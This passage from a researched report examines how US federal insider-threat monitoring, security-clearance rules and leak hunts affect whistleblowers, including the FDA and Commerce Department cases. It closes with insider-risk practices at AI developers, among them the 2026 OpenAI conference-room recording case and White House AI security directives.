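Investigators never fully settled whether anyone had used the captured passwords. In a July 2012 letter published by the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley (2012), the senator noted that the FDA had cited only one unnamed engineer when it denied using them. The scientists' lawyer said they did not recall opening some of the captured documents at work. The inspector general later found no evidence that the passwords had been used, but relied partly on interviews with the contractors who had done the monitoring.

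Neither 2014 report judged whether the devices were dangerous. In May 2012, the Office of Special Counsel had found the scientists' safety claims strong enough to justify a full investigation, according to Truthout's *In Vast Effort, FDA Spied on E-Mails of Its Own Scientists*. Pink Sheet's *FDA Email Spying* reported that the health department's inspector general then began examining how the FDA reviewed devices. The same employees may therefore have both broken confidentiality rules and raised a serious safety concern.

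The joint staff report also describes monitoring at the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping. Managers there allegedly used Spector 360 on employees whose opinions contradicted the chairman's. The commission's inspector general asked them to stop, but they continued.

### The Special Counsel's memorandum

The FDA case led to the first government-wide guidance on the subject. On June 20, 2012, VanRoekel and Bershteyn of the White House budget office sent agencies a memorandum by Carolyn Lerner, who headed the Office of Special Counsel. In *Office of Special Counsel Memorandum on Agency Monitoring Policies* (2012), they urged agencies to make sure that monitoring did not discourage employees from reporting wrongdoing through appropriate channels.

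Lerner called it "highly problematic" for an agency to design monitoring to target protected disclosures to her office or to inspectors general. She warned that her office might find retaliation if an agency deliberately targeted a complaint, a draft of one, or the complainant's later messages to the watchdog, or if it searched someone's email simply because they had made a protected disclosure.

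These warnings all concern deliberate targeting. The memorandum gave no instructions for handling complaints that software captures by accident, which is what the inspector general believed had happened at the FDA. It also left out disclosures to Congress. Issa and Grassley's staff objected to this and asked for a study of whether agencies were following the guidance.

The Office of Special Counsel updated the memorandum on February 1, 2018, and this time cited employees' legal right to give information to Congress. According to POGO's *Insider Threat Programs Could Chill Whistleblowing, Agency Warns*, the new guidance told agencies to check whether insider-threat programs and email monitoring were deterring whistleblowers. The 2018 version is the latest on the office's *Policies* page.

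### The senators and the intelligence director

By 2014 the national program was spreading this kind of monitoring software through the intelligence agencies. That February, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that he wanted to monitor clearance holders' electronic behavior "on the job as well as off the job".

In a letter dated June 18, 2014, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, and Senator Grassley accepted that some clearance holders might need closer monitoring (Wyden and Grassley 2014). But they warned that employees could not complain in confidence if agencies routinely monitored their messages to inspectors general or Congress and passed them to agency leaders. Employees without a confidential channel might go public, which could harm national security.

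The senators asked for rules against singling out whistleblowers and for limits on collecting protected communications. They wrote that if software accidentally captured a disclosure, it should never go to an official the whistleblower had accused. They also asked Clapper to confirm that the government would not monitor congressional staff who held clearances.

Clapper agreed not to monitor congressional staff and said the programs would not intentionally target whistleblowers, according to a summary from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Some of the safeguards were still under development. Clapper also told the senators that monitors would not alert agency leaders to intercepted disclosures, according to *Falsehood shames Clapper, Brennan and pledge to protect whistleblowers*, an opinion column in The Hill.

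Months earlier, in two classified notices dated March 28 and 31, 2014, the intelligence agencies' own inspector general had told Clapper and the congressional intelligence committees that routine CIA counterintelligence monitoring had accessed communications related to whistleblowers. Grassley asked for the notices to be declassified that April and was still asking three years later, as his letter published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2017) shows. A new inspector general, Michael Atkinson, delivered declassified versions in November 2018 (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2018).

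Eddington reported in Just Security that the people monitored included Dan Meyer, the official in the inspector general's office who received whistleblowers' complaints. The CIA had therefore captured some of his messages.

The column in The Hill accused Clapper of making a false promise. The inspector general's 2018 summary supports a narrower criticism. It describes the monitoring as routine, which is consistent with Clapper's statement that nobody would intentionally target whistleblowers. But the monitoring had still exposed the messages, and Clapper had been in a position to know that when he replied to the senators.

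### Safeguards and their gaps

One possible safeguard is to have the monitoring software ignore messages to and from the addresses of inspectors general, the Office of Special Counsel and congressional committees. This would protect the finished message, but the software could still capture earlier drafts, supporting files and printing. It also works poorly for personal lawyers, because the agency doesn't know their addresses. Employees would have to register their lawyers in advance, which would suggest that they were preparing a complaint.

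A filter team could recognize a draft complaint that an address list would miss. Its members, who take no part in the investigation, would read the captured material and remove anything protected before investigators saw it. Prosecutors use such teams to avoid reading a suspect's correspondence with a lawyer. But the team would still read the complaint, and if it worked for the same agency, the whistleblower would have to trust colleagues they had not chosen to tell.

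Issa and Grassley's staff recommended that the FDA learn to identify and filter protected communications so it would not keep or share them. The task force's 2017 chapter on monitoring lists neither excluded addresses nor filter teams among its standards or best practices.

The FDA's interim policy of September 2013 required advance approval for monitoring. Only three top officials could give it, and the monitoring needed a written justification, a legal review and a narrow scope. The inspector general thought this addressed his recommendations. The committee staff disagreed, because officials could still read any protected messages that approved monitoring captured. Advance approval also offers little protection on a classified network where software monitors everyone all the time, since no one has to decide to start monitoring a particular person.

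Agencies in the national program rely mainly on restricting access to monitoring data. Many store the data on separate networks and limit it to authorized staff. This protects a whistleblower from curious coworkers and, if the hub's staff do not share the matter with others, from an accused supervisor. It gives less protection to someone who complains about the insider-threat program or the agency's leaders, because the program's senior official answers to the head of the agency.

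At several agencies, supervisors, peers or outside staff also audit what analysts have looked at and whether they stayed within legal and ethical limits. These audits can catch an analyst who reads a colleague's email out of curiosity or as a favor to a manager, but they would not catch the analyst who found the contracts officer's complaint while following up a printing alert, because that analyst broke no rule.

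## What happens to flagged whistleblowers, and whether others stay silent

An analyst who finds a confidential complaint while following up an alert still has to decide what to do about the alert. Hubs generally can't punish anyone, so they close the case or pass it to an office that can act on it. What happens to the whistleblower then depends on which office gets the case and whether the whistleblower's job requires a security clearance.

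### From an alert to a sanction

If the hub closes the case, the employee may never learn that it existed. The Department of Commerce's *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021) describes what other agencies told reviewers about how they refer cases. Some keep their hubs strictly separate from criminal and counterintelligence investigators. Those hubs analyze each case first, then send it to law enforcement, the personnel office, an employee assistance program or a supervisor, depending on what they find.

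Sending the case to a supervisor may help an employee who is in debt or unwell, but it can be the worst choice for a whistleblower, who may have accused that same supervisor. The table shows the main outcomes and how a whistleblower can challenge each one.

| Outcome | Who decides | How a whistleblower can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The hub | Hardly at all, because they may not know about the case |
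| Counseling or closer supervision | Personnel staff or a manager | Usually only by complaining to the inspector general |
| Demotion or dismissal | Managers | Most civil servants can go to the Office of Special Counsel and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals |
| Suspended or revoked clearance | The agency's security office | By alleging reprisal to the inspector general, with no court review of the merits |
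| Prosecution | The Justice Department | At trial, without a public-interest defense under the Espionage Act |

Few cases are prosecuted, but computer records can make a case move very quickly. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, printed a classified report about Russian attempts to hack US election officials and mailed it to The Intercept. The outlet showed a copy to the government. An internal audit then found that six people had printed the report and that only Winner's work computer showed email contact with the outlet. The FBI arrested her within days, and a court later sentenced her to five years and three months in prison. The audit began with a known leak, so investigators didn't need behavioral warning signs to find her.

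There are no public figures on how many alerts lead to each outcome, or on how many of the people flagged were whistleblowers. A hub that respected confidentiality would struggle to count the whistleblowers, because it should not know who has complained to an inspector general. The earlier base-rate illustration had more whistleblowers than spies among the people flagged, but it used invented numbers.

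### Why clearance decisions are hard to contest

An agency that fires a whistleblower has to defend the firing. If it revokes the whistleblower's clearance instead, it can then dismiss them for no longer qualifying for the job, and outside reviewers can examine very little of that decision.

This rule comes from *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a base in Washington State that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose two of them and his past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so the Navy fired him. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the board could rule on if the Navy had been right to deny the clearance.

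The Court ruled, five to three, that the board may not review whether a clearance denial was justified. According to the opinion, published on FindLaw, the board may check whether the job required a clearance, whether the agency had denied it, whether the agency followed the required procedures, and whether a transfer to a less sensitive job was feasible.

Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned mainly that the power to decide whom to trust with secrets comes from the President's role as commander in chief, and that outsiders lack the expertise to make the predictions about future behavior that clearance decisions require. Agencies grant clearances only when doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, so any errors should be on the side of denial. The board asks whether the evidence makes an agency's case more likely than not, a test that would have shifted the benefit of the doubt to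 the employee.

Egan was not a whistleblower, and the reasoning makes sense for someone with his record. But a manager who wants to punish a complainant can cite poor judgment or an unauthorized search of files, and a reviewer who can't examine the merits can't tell that pretext from a cautious prediction. In 2000 a federal appeals court applied *Egan* to an employee who said the State Department had suspended his clearance for whistleblowing, and held that the board could not hear that claim either. Courts can still hear some constitutional claims, but not claims of retaliation under the whistleblower statutes.

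Obama's 2012 directive on intelligence whistleblowers created a separate route for employees who believe an agency took away their access in reprisal. They can complain to the agency's inspector general, according to the official guide *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*. Congress passed a similar law in 2014, which is now section 3341 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

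Under the statute, the employee must first show that a protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the decision, a fairly easy standard to meet. The agency can still win by showing that it would probably have made the same decision without the disclosure. In judging this, the reviewer must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's view of the threat to national security. Under the 1989 whistleblower act, by comparison, an agency must prove the same point by clear and convincing evidence, with no such deference.

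An employee who wins can get back pay, up to $300,000 in damages and, as far as practicable, their old position. One who loses has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. The statute gives no right to go to court at any stage.

An employee also can't use this appeal against a suspension that lasts a year or less while the agency investigates, and the agency head can extend that period by certifying an imminent danger to national security. An employee may therefore go a year without pay before being able to allege reprisal through this route.

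A lawyer writing for ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, described victories under the 2012 directive as "few and far between". He added that retaliating managers often leave a trail of emails, and that agencies tend to give in once an employee obtains the emails through a records request. This is one lawyer's experience, but it suggests that embarrassing an agency may sometimes protect employees better than the formal appeal does.

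### Suspended clearances at the Justice Department

The best figures on delay come from *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Department of Justice’s Compliance with Whistleblower Protections* (2024), a memorandum by Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general. Over the previous five years, the FBI had suspended the clearances of 106 employees for six months or longer while it investigated them. On average, 527 days passed before the FBI reached a decision or the employee left.

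Every FBI job requires a top-secret clearance, so the bureau routinely suspends employees without pay and bars them from its buildings when it suspends their clearances. The Justice Department let these employees allege reprisal only after a final decision to revoke their clearances, although federal law entitled them to do so after a year of suspension. In one case, the FBI took about 15 months to revoke an employee's clearance and another four months to give him the information behind its decision. By May 2024, he had gone more than two years without pay, and his request for reconsideration was still pending.

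Horowitz warned that managers could misuse this process to push someone into resigning, simply by getting the person's clearance suspended and waiting. He did not find that they had done so, and he cautioned that his concerns about the procedure were not a judgment on any individual complaint. The 106 employees include everyone with a long suspension, whether or not they had reported wrongdoing.

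Very few FBI employees formally allege that a security clearance decision was retaliation for whistleblowing. The FBI conducted 1,150 clearance investigations from 2018 through 2022 and revoked 243 clearances, according to *Whistleblower Protection* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. From 2018 through 2023, the inspector general closed only four complaints in which an FBI whistleblower alleged a retaliatory clearance decision, and upheld none. In three, he found that the FBI would have acted even without the whistleblowing, because of offenses such as theft or giving classified information to an outsider. In the fourth, the action was not a clearance decision.

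These numbers may be low because retaliation through clearances is rare, or because employees did not know how to seek review. Mandatory FBI training did not mention the inspector general's review, and the bureau told at least one employee that the deadline for appeal was 30 days when the law allowed 90. Four complaints are also too few to show much about how the inspector general judges such cases.

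The department changed its policy in July 2024 to allow complaints once a suspension has lasted a year. GAO found that the new policy still did not require the department to take corrective action when the inspector general confirms reprisal, although the statute requires it.

Some employees get their clearances back. The FBI restored the clearance of Marcus Allen, an employee who had testified to Congress as a whistleblower, in a letter he received on May 31, 2024, three weeks after Horowitz's memorandum. The bureau wrote that it had investigated the original concerns and found them "sufficiently mitigated", according to Whistleblower Network News' *FBI Reinstates Security Clearance of Agent Who Testified Before Congress*. The bureau did not concede retaliation in the letter.

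Clearance investigators can also ask improperly about an employee's political opinions. Empower Oversight (2024), a group that represents whistleblowers, complained in June 2024 about the FBI's treatment of a client whose clearance the bureau had revoked in April 2023. The client waited until January 2024 for part of the investigative file, appealed in April and then retired without a decision. In January 2026 the Justice Department's inspector general published a memorandum on the interviews in that investigation. The FBI had a legitimate reason to investigate the client, because he had entered a restricted area near the Capitol during the riot of January 6, 2021. But its investigators also asked witnesses whether he had voiced support for President Trump, according to DOJ OIG (2026).

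The FBI's Security Division ran these investigations, not an insider-threat hub, but a hub's referral can start the same process. A wrongly flagged whistleblower could then lose more than a year's pay before anyone corrects the mistake.

### The Commerce Department's threat unit

The most detailed public record of an insider-threat hub that went wrong concerns the Commerce Department's Investigations and Threat Management Service. The department set up the unit in 2006. The unit investigated crimes and security violations and assessed threats to the Secretary of Commerce, and in September 2014 the department also made it the insider-threat hub. By 2021 it had 13 employees, 11 of them criminal investigators, and George Lee had been its only director.

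The same small team now analyzed warning signs and investigated the people who showed them. Congress had never given the team police powers, and its agents relied on a deputation from the US Marshals Service. The Marshals understood this as permission to carry weapons and make arrests while protecting the Secretary or the department's property, but the team treated it as authority to investigate espionage, organized crime and money laundering.

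The unit opened between 428 and 821 cases a year from 2015 through 2019. In 2021, Department of Commerce reviewers found about 1,945 open cases, only 54 of which had reached full investigation. Most of the rest were preliminary files, many on people who had merely written to the Secretary. The reviewers could find only two investigations in the unit's history that had led to criminal charges.

In July 2021 the Republican minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee called the unit "a rogue, unaccountable police force". They had conducted more than 100 interviews and heard from over two dozen whistleblowers, many of them current or former agents of the unit.

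According to the Senate staff, Lee and other officials opened inquiries into agents who questioned the unit's legal authority, and drove some of them out. After agents left, officials searched their offices and computers and reported finding classified documents in unclassified areas. Whistleblowers said officials had changed the documents' classification afterward. If so, the officials manufactured the security violations that put the former agents' clearances at risk.

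John Costello, whom the Trump administration had brought in to impose controls on the unit, left in January 2021. The unit then investigated whether employees had leaked sensitive information to him. It persuaded the department's security director to suspend secure-room access for three people associated with Costello, although the Senate staff found no evidence of a leak.

Employees elsewhere in the department also came under suspicion. One, a foreign-born military veteran, reported that conspiracy theorists were harassing him online. The unit then investigated him, delaying the transfer of his clearance by two years before department officials decided that its allegations had no merit. A lawyer who had met a foreign official with the US embassy's approval was interrogated several times and, nearly a decade later, had not received another raise in grade. Neither was a whistleblower in the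 usual sense, but the veteran's treatment is unlikely to encourage colleagues to report problems.

The unit also investigated Sherry Chen, the Weather Service hydrologist. In a lawsuit described in Axios' *Commerce unit went "rogue" with race-based investigations, Senate report says*, she claimed that its agents questioned her for seven hours, refused her a lawyer and made her write an incriminating statement. The agents then referred her case to the FBI.

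The department's own reviewers interviewed 47 people and confirmed much of the mismanagement. The unit had no clear standard for asking to see employees' email and sometimes made its requests by phone, leaving no record. Someone alleged that the unit had once obtained an employee's messages to read their correspondence with the inspector general. The inspector general's staff could not establish the reason for the request. The unit also made its own supervisors, and even department lawyers, sign nondisclosure agreements, which discouraged them from discussing the unit with one another.

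The Senate staff and the reviewers also disagreed about ethnic bias. The Senate staff concluded that the unit had targeted employees of Chinese ancestry. The reviewers confirmed that it had searched several bureaus' servers for Mandarin phrases, but found no firsthand or documentary evidence that ethnic bias had motivated any particular case. The two groups also disagreed about a four-year investigation of the office that briefed the Secretary on intelligence. The Senate staff called it baseless, while the reviewers thought it was justified at the outset but went on far too long. The department had paid that office's sidelined staff about $1.2 million, and prosecutors declined all three cases the unit referred.

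The Senate staff relied heavily on people who had quarreled with the unit, some of whom spoke anonymously. The reviewers worked for the department that had failed to supervise the unit. The agreement between the staff and the reviewers on the weak legal authority, the abandoned cases and the poor records is therefore more persuasive than either account alone. There is less to compare on reprisals, because the reviewers left individual misconduct to confidential personnel proceedings.

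In March 2021 the department took away the agents' weapons and suspended their criminal investigations. On May 14 it halted all the unit's investigative work. In September the reviewers recommended abolishing the unit, and the department agreed. The reviewers also proposed a new hub, which civil-liberties experts would help oversee. It would analyze cases but leave criminal and counterintelligence investigations to others, such as the inspector general or the FBI. In December 2022 Senators Roger Wicker and Charles Grassley asked Justice Department Inspector General Horowitz to investigate how the unit had obtained and used its marshals' powers (Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker, Grassley Urge DOJ Inspector General to Investigate Abuses*).

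The national insider-threat program can't be blamed for all of this, because the unit was eight years old when it became a hub and had already claimed most of its excessive powers. Its files don't clearly separate insider-threat cases from the rest, so nobody can say how many of the abuses began with an insider-threat flag. But the department gave the hub role to a unit that was already investigating without proper authority, and the unit kept that role for more than six years. Complaints about the unit had reached the department's inspector general, Peggy Gustafson, by 2017, but the department suspended the unit's investigations only after receiving a report from her office in March 2021.

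### Leak hunts and discipline in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, federal officials have disciplined open critics and used polygraphs to look for reporters' sources. Some of these cases had little to do with insider-threat programs, even when officials used similar language.

The Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 signers of a critical letter on leave in July 2025 and later fired several of them. A spokesperson said the agency had no tolerance for bureaucrats "sabotaging" the administration's agenda. That August, employees of the Federal Emergency Management Agency wrote to Congress that cuts had left the country less prepared for disasters. The next day, the agency put around 30 of those who had signed by name on leave. There is no public evidence that an insider-threat office was involved in either case, and neither agency needed one to identify employees who had published their names.

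In July 2025, The New York Times reported that the FBI had used polygraphs to search for leakers and had asked some senior employees whether they had ever said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. Criticizing a director does not leak information or harm anyone's security. It is not publicly known whether the bureau's insider-threat staff took part.

In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. She accused them of politicizing or leaking intelligence but published no evidence against individuals. Some had signed a 2019 statement supporting an impeachment inquiry into Trump. Gabbard said she was acting on the President's instructions, so the decision came from political leaders, not from a hub's analysis. *Egan* still makes such a decision difficult to challenge.

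The largest known polygraph search took place at the Pentagon in the summer of 2026, after news outlets published classified details about US weapons stockpiles. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that investigators tested several dozen people, including combatant commanders. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports that about 50 of those tested worked for the Joint Staff, which supports the nation's most senior military officers. One source told CBS News that officials also worried that someone might be working for a foreign intelligence service, so investigators were using the same tests to look for both a spy and a newspaper's source. Two sources said nobody had failed the questions about leaking to the media.

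The Pentagon used polygraph tests to search for whoever had disclosed classified information, a kind of disclosure any government would investigate. The source may or may not have wanted to warn the public about a weapons shortage. Schneid (2026), in *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, treated the tests as a sign of how far the department would go to stop unauthorized disclosures. It is unclear whether an insider-threat office helped choose the people tested.

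McHardy (2026) reports in *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* that by November the Justice Department was threatening its senior officials with lie-detector tests over leaks. The role of the department's insider-threat program is also unclear in this case.

Polygraphs also produce false positives. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) drew on a 27-year CIA career to warn that the tests appear more certain than they are. In 2003, the National Research Council illustrated the problem with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees. An innocent person who fails, or a whistleblower who grows nervous when an examiner asks about unauthorized contacts, may then face the same clearance process as a suspected leaker.

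### Whether employees stay silent

A program can deter whistleblowers without punishing many of them. A chilling effect occurs when people stay silent because they fear the consequences of speaking. It is hard to measure because an employee who decides not to complain usually leaves no record of the decision.

Interviews provide the most direct evidence. For *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union spoke to 46 journalists, 42 lawyers, and a few current or former officials. Many of the journalists said government sources had become more afraid to talk, even about unclassified matters, and some connected this to the insider-threat program. But they also pointed to leak prosecutions and to Snowden's 2013 revelations about mass surveillance.

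Reporters who talk to dozens of officials are well placed to notice a change in mood, but they are describing other people's fears, and they know most about sources who go to the press. An employee who is too frightened to call a reporter may still be willing to see an inspector general. The organizations also chose whom to interview, so their sample can't show what share of federal employees shared those fears.

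PEN America, which defends writers' freedom of expression, reached similar conclusions in *Secret Sources* (2015). It interviewed whistleblowers, lawyers, journalists and people with government experience, and argued that weak legal protection and Espionage Act prosecutions were discouraging disclosures in the public interest. Such interviewees understand the risks unusually well, but many had already spoken out or represented someone who had, and measuring a chilling effect depends most on employees who never spoke out.

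The Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees about whistleblowing in 1992 and again in 2010, when more than 42,000 responded. In both years, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats of reprisal. Obama created the insider-threat program in 2011, so retaliation was common long before it. The 2010 respondents also cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about whether they would suffer for making it. Employees who expected the government to ignore their complaints could therefore stay silent even if they didn't fear retaliation.

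The Office of Personnel Management's annual survey of federal employees has asked whether they could disclose a suspected violation of law without fear of reprisal. About six in ten said yes in the early 2010s, while agencies were setting up their programs, and roughly two-thirds said yes by 2019. This is evidence against a large government-wide chilling effect.

The survey provides much less evidence about the employees the program watches most closely. It leaves out most of the intelligence workforce, and many respondents have no clearance and never use a classified network. Fear could have grown among cleared employees while it declined among everyone else. The answers also reflect changes in management, whistleblower law and the political climate.

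Complaint counts are even harder to interpret. Federal employees' disclosures to the Office of Special Counsel roughly doubled between 2011 and 2015, while the program was spreading. Much of the increase came from the Department of Veterans Affairs, where employees had revealed in 2014 that hospitals were hiding long waits for treatment. That scandal may have persuaded other staff that someone would listen.

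Retaliation complaints at the FBI also rose. According to GAO, the Justice Department offices that rule on them closed 16 from 2009 through 2013 and 50 from 2018 through 2022. In the earlier period, investigators closed half of the complaints partly because the employee had reported wrongdoing to the wrong person. In 2016 Congress extended protection to FBI employees who report to their own supervisors. The later increase may mean that more employees had a valid claim, that more suffered retaliation or that more knew their rights. A decrease could likewise mean either better treatment or greater fear.

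The Commerce Department case comes closest to linking a hub to employees' fears. Many of the department's employees worried that the unit had investigated them, and several of the unit's own agents suspected their supervisors of reading their email. The department's reviewers thought that the unit's badges and claims to police powers had made staff reluctant to question it. They did not measure how many people had held back a complaint, and a hub without guns or criminal investigators might cause much less fear.

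Because agencies set up their programs at different times, a better test could compare employees' fear of reprisal before and after each agency began monitoring, with agencies that had not yet started as a control group. It would need separate results for people with clearances. No such study appears to have been published. The Office of Personnel Management also canceled its 2025 survey, which left a gap in the main official record of employees' fear of reprisal in the year the new round of leak hunts began.

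## Government-style insider-risk practices at AI developers

AI developers worry about insiders for much the same reason as the agencies that began monitoring their staff after WikiLeaks. Many employees need wide access to do their jobs, and one of them can take the work of thousands of people. Developers have adopted some of the government's methods, and since June 2026 the government has offered to help with others.

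### What developers fear from insiders

Model weights are the most obvious target for theft, and a thief can often remove a copied model's safety restrictions with a little more training. Because the weights of a large model fill very large files that few employees have a reason to move, a company can limit who may open them and watch for large transfers out of its systems.

Research secrets are harder to guard. A method that makes training much cheaper might fit on one page, and an engineer could explain it over dinner, where no monitoring software would record it.

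Foreign states and companies may also recruit employees. In 2024 a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

Insiders can also endanger dissidents, as an older case shows. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* describes charges against two Twitter employees accused of passing users' private information to Saudi officials. The users included critics of the Saudi government, according to the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A jury convicted one of the two employees, Abouammo, in 2022. Tighter limits on what Twitter's staff could look up would have protected those critics.

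RAND, a research organization that has long worked for the US military, responded to such worries with a security plan in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report describes 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. It recommends storing weights on a few closely watched systems, giving fewer people access, and setting up insider-threat programs.

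Developers adopted parts of this plan. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels to describe how much security its models would need. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections for the weights of its newest model. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Anthropic did not design these protections to stop nation-states or sophisticated insiders, so they left out part of the danger that the government program exists to address.

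### The recording device in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days. On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The case has not yet gone to trial.

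Prosecutors have described evidence that Alfozan planted the recorder. Office cameras recorded him near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. After OpenAI found the device, it put a camera in the room, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television. He also allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder elsewhere in the building, as ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports. Prosecutors also allege that he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

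There is much less evidence about who the recordings were for. The complaint gives no purpose for them, and the only charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Yet when prosecutors announced the charge, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, referred to "foreign threats".

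The Saudi connection came up mainly in the argument over bail. Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. In May, this person wrote that the country needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026)). He also had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his whole bond, which Judge Alex Tse compared to a blank check. On October 19, Tse ordered Alfozan held, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

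Five weeks later, on November 24, Tse changed his mind and set a $1 million bond, half of it guaranteed by three of Alfozan's friends, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Alfozan's lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. Tse was ruling on bail, so his remark does not clear Alfozan of planting the device, and prosecutors could still bring other charges.

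The charge is unrelated to whistleblowing, but some of the evidence would also be consistent with it. Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. An employee who suspected executives of hiding a safety problem might ask similar questions to learn who had discussed it and when. A hidden recorder is much harder to explain innocently, and the law generally forbids secretly recording other people's private conversations, even for a good cause.

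OpenAI also started with the device: its staff found the recorder, used the company's own AI models to trace its origin, and then identified a suspect. The investigators who traced Reality Winner through print records also began with a known incident. Neither OpenAI nor the government needed to score employees' moods to find these suspects, though a warning sign might have led OpenAI to the recorder sooner.

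In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers similarly called for tighter controls on what AI companies' employees can access.

### Employees who wanted stronger security

Some OpenAI employees had been asking for such controls for years. In November 2026, Reuters reported that employees had raised concerns before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 (republished by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). They took their warnings to senior leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

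Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material.

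OpenAI disputed part of this account. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the model weights. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states. Reuters's five sources are unnamed, and their view of management's motives is harder to check than their description of the repository. But one of them said that in August, before anyone found the recorder, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, which suggests that the company saw a problem.

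Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Slower access to code delays research, so a manager under pressure to ship may see someone who keeps asking for restrictions as an obstacle.

These employees were dissenters who wanted their employer to take insider threats more seriously. A program that treated persistent complaints as disgruntlement could flag them, along with the warnings it needed. The Pentagon's researchers had spent years trying to get employees to report security problems, which OpenAI's staff did without being made to.

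The employees' remedy also threatened whistleblowers less than behavioral profiling did. A rule that nobody may copy the weights without a second person applies equally to contented and angry employees, so nobody has to judge their loyalty. Restricting access to documents is riskier for whistleblowers. It may put evidence of wrongdoing out of reach, and once most staff stay within their own projects, someone who looks outside theirs will stand out more.

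### What the US government asks of AI companies

In June 2026 the White House issued two documents that brought insider-risk policy closer to AI developers, though neither requires the companies to vet their staff.

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and "insider-risk", according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Since these conditions apply to the government's access, they seem aimed at least partly at officials who might leak or steal a company's model. The order also states that it does not create mandatory licensing, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation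 and Security* (2026).

Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went further. It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help secure data centers, assist with "personnel vetting" and provide technical support similar to what defense contractors receive. They had 120 days, until October 3, to develop the partnerships.

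Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* describes the effort as voluntary for companies, but a developer that wants government business may find it awkward to refuse help with vetting. The memorandum's larger purpose is to get AI to security agencies faster. According to Government Executive (2026), it reflects a view in the White House that those agencies have been too slow to adopt frontier tools.

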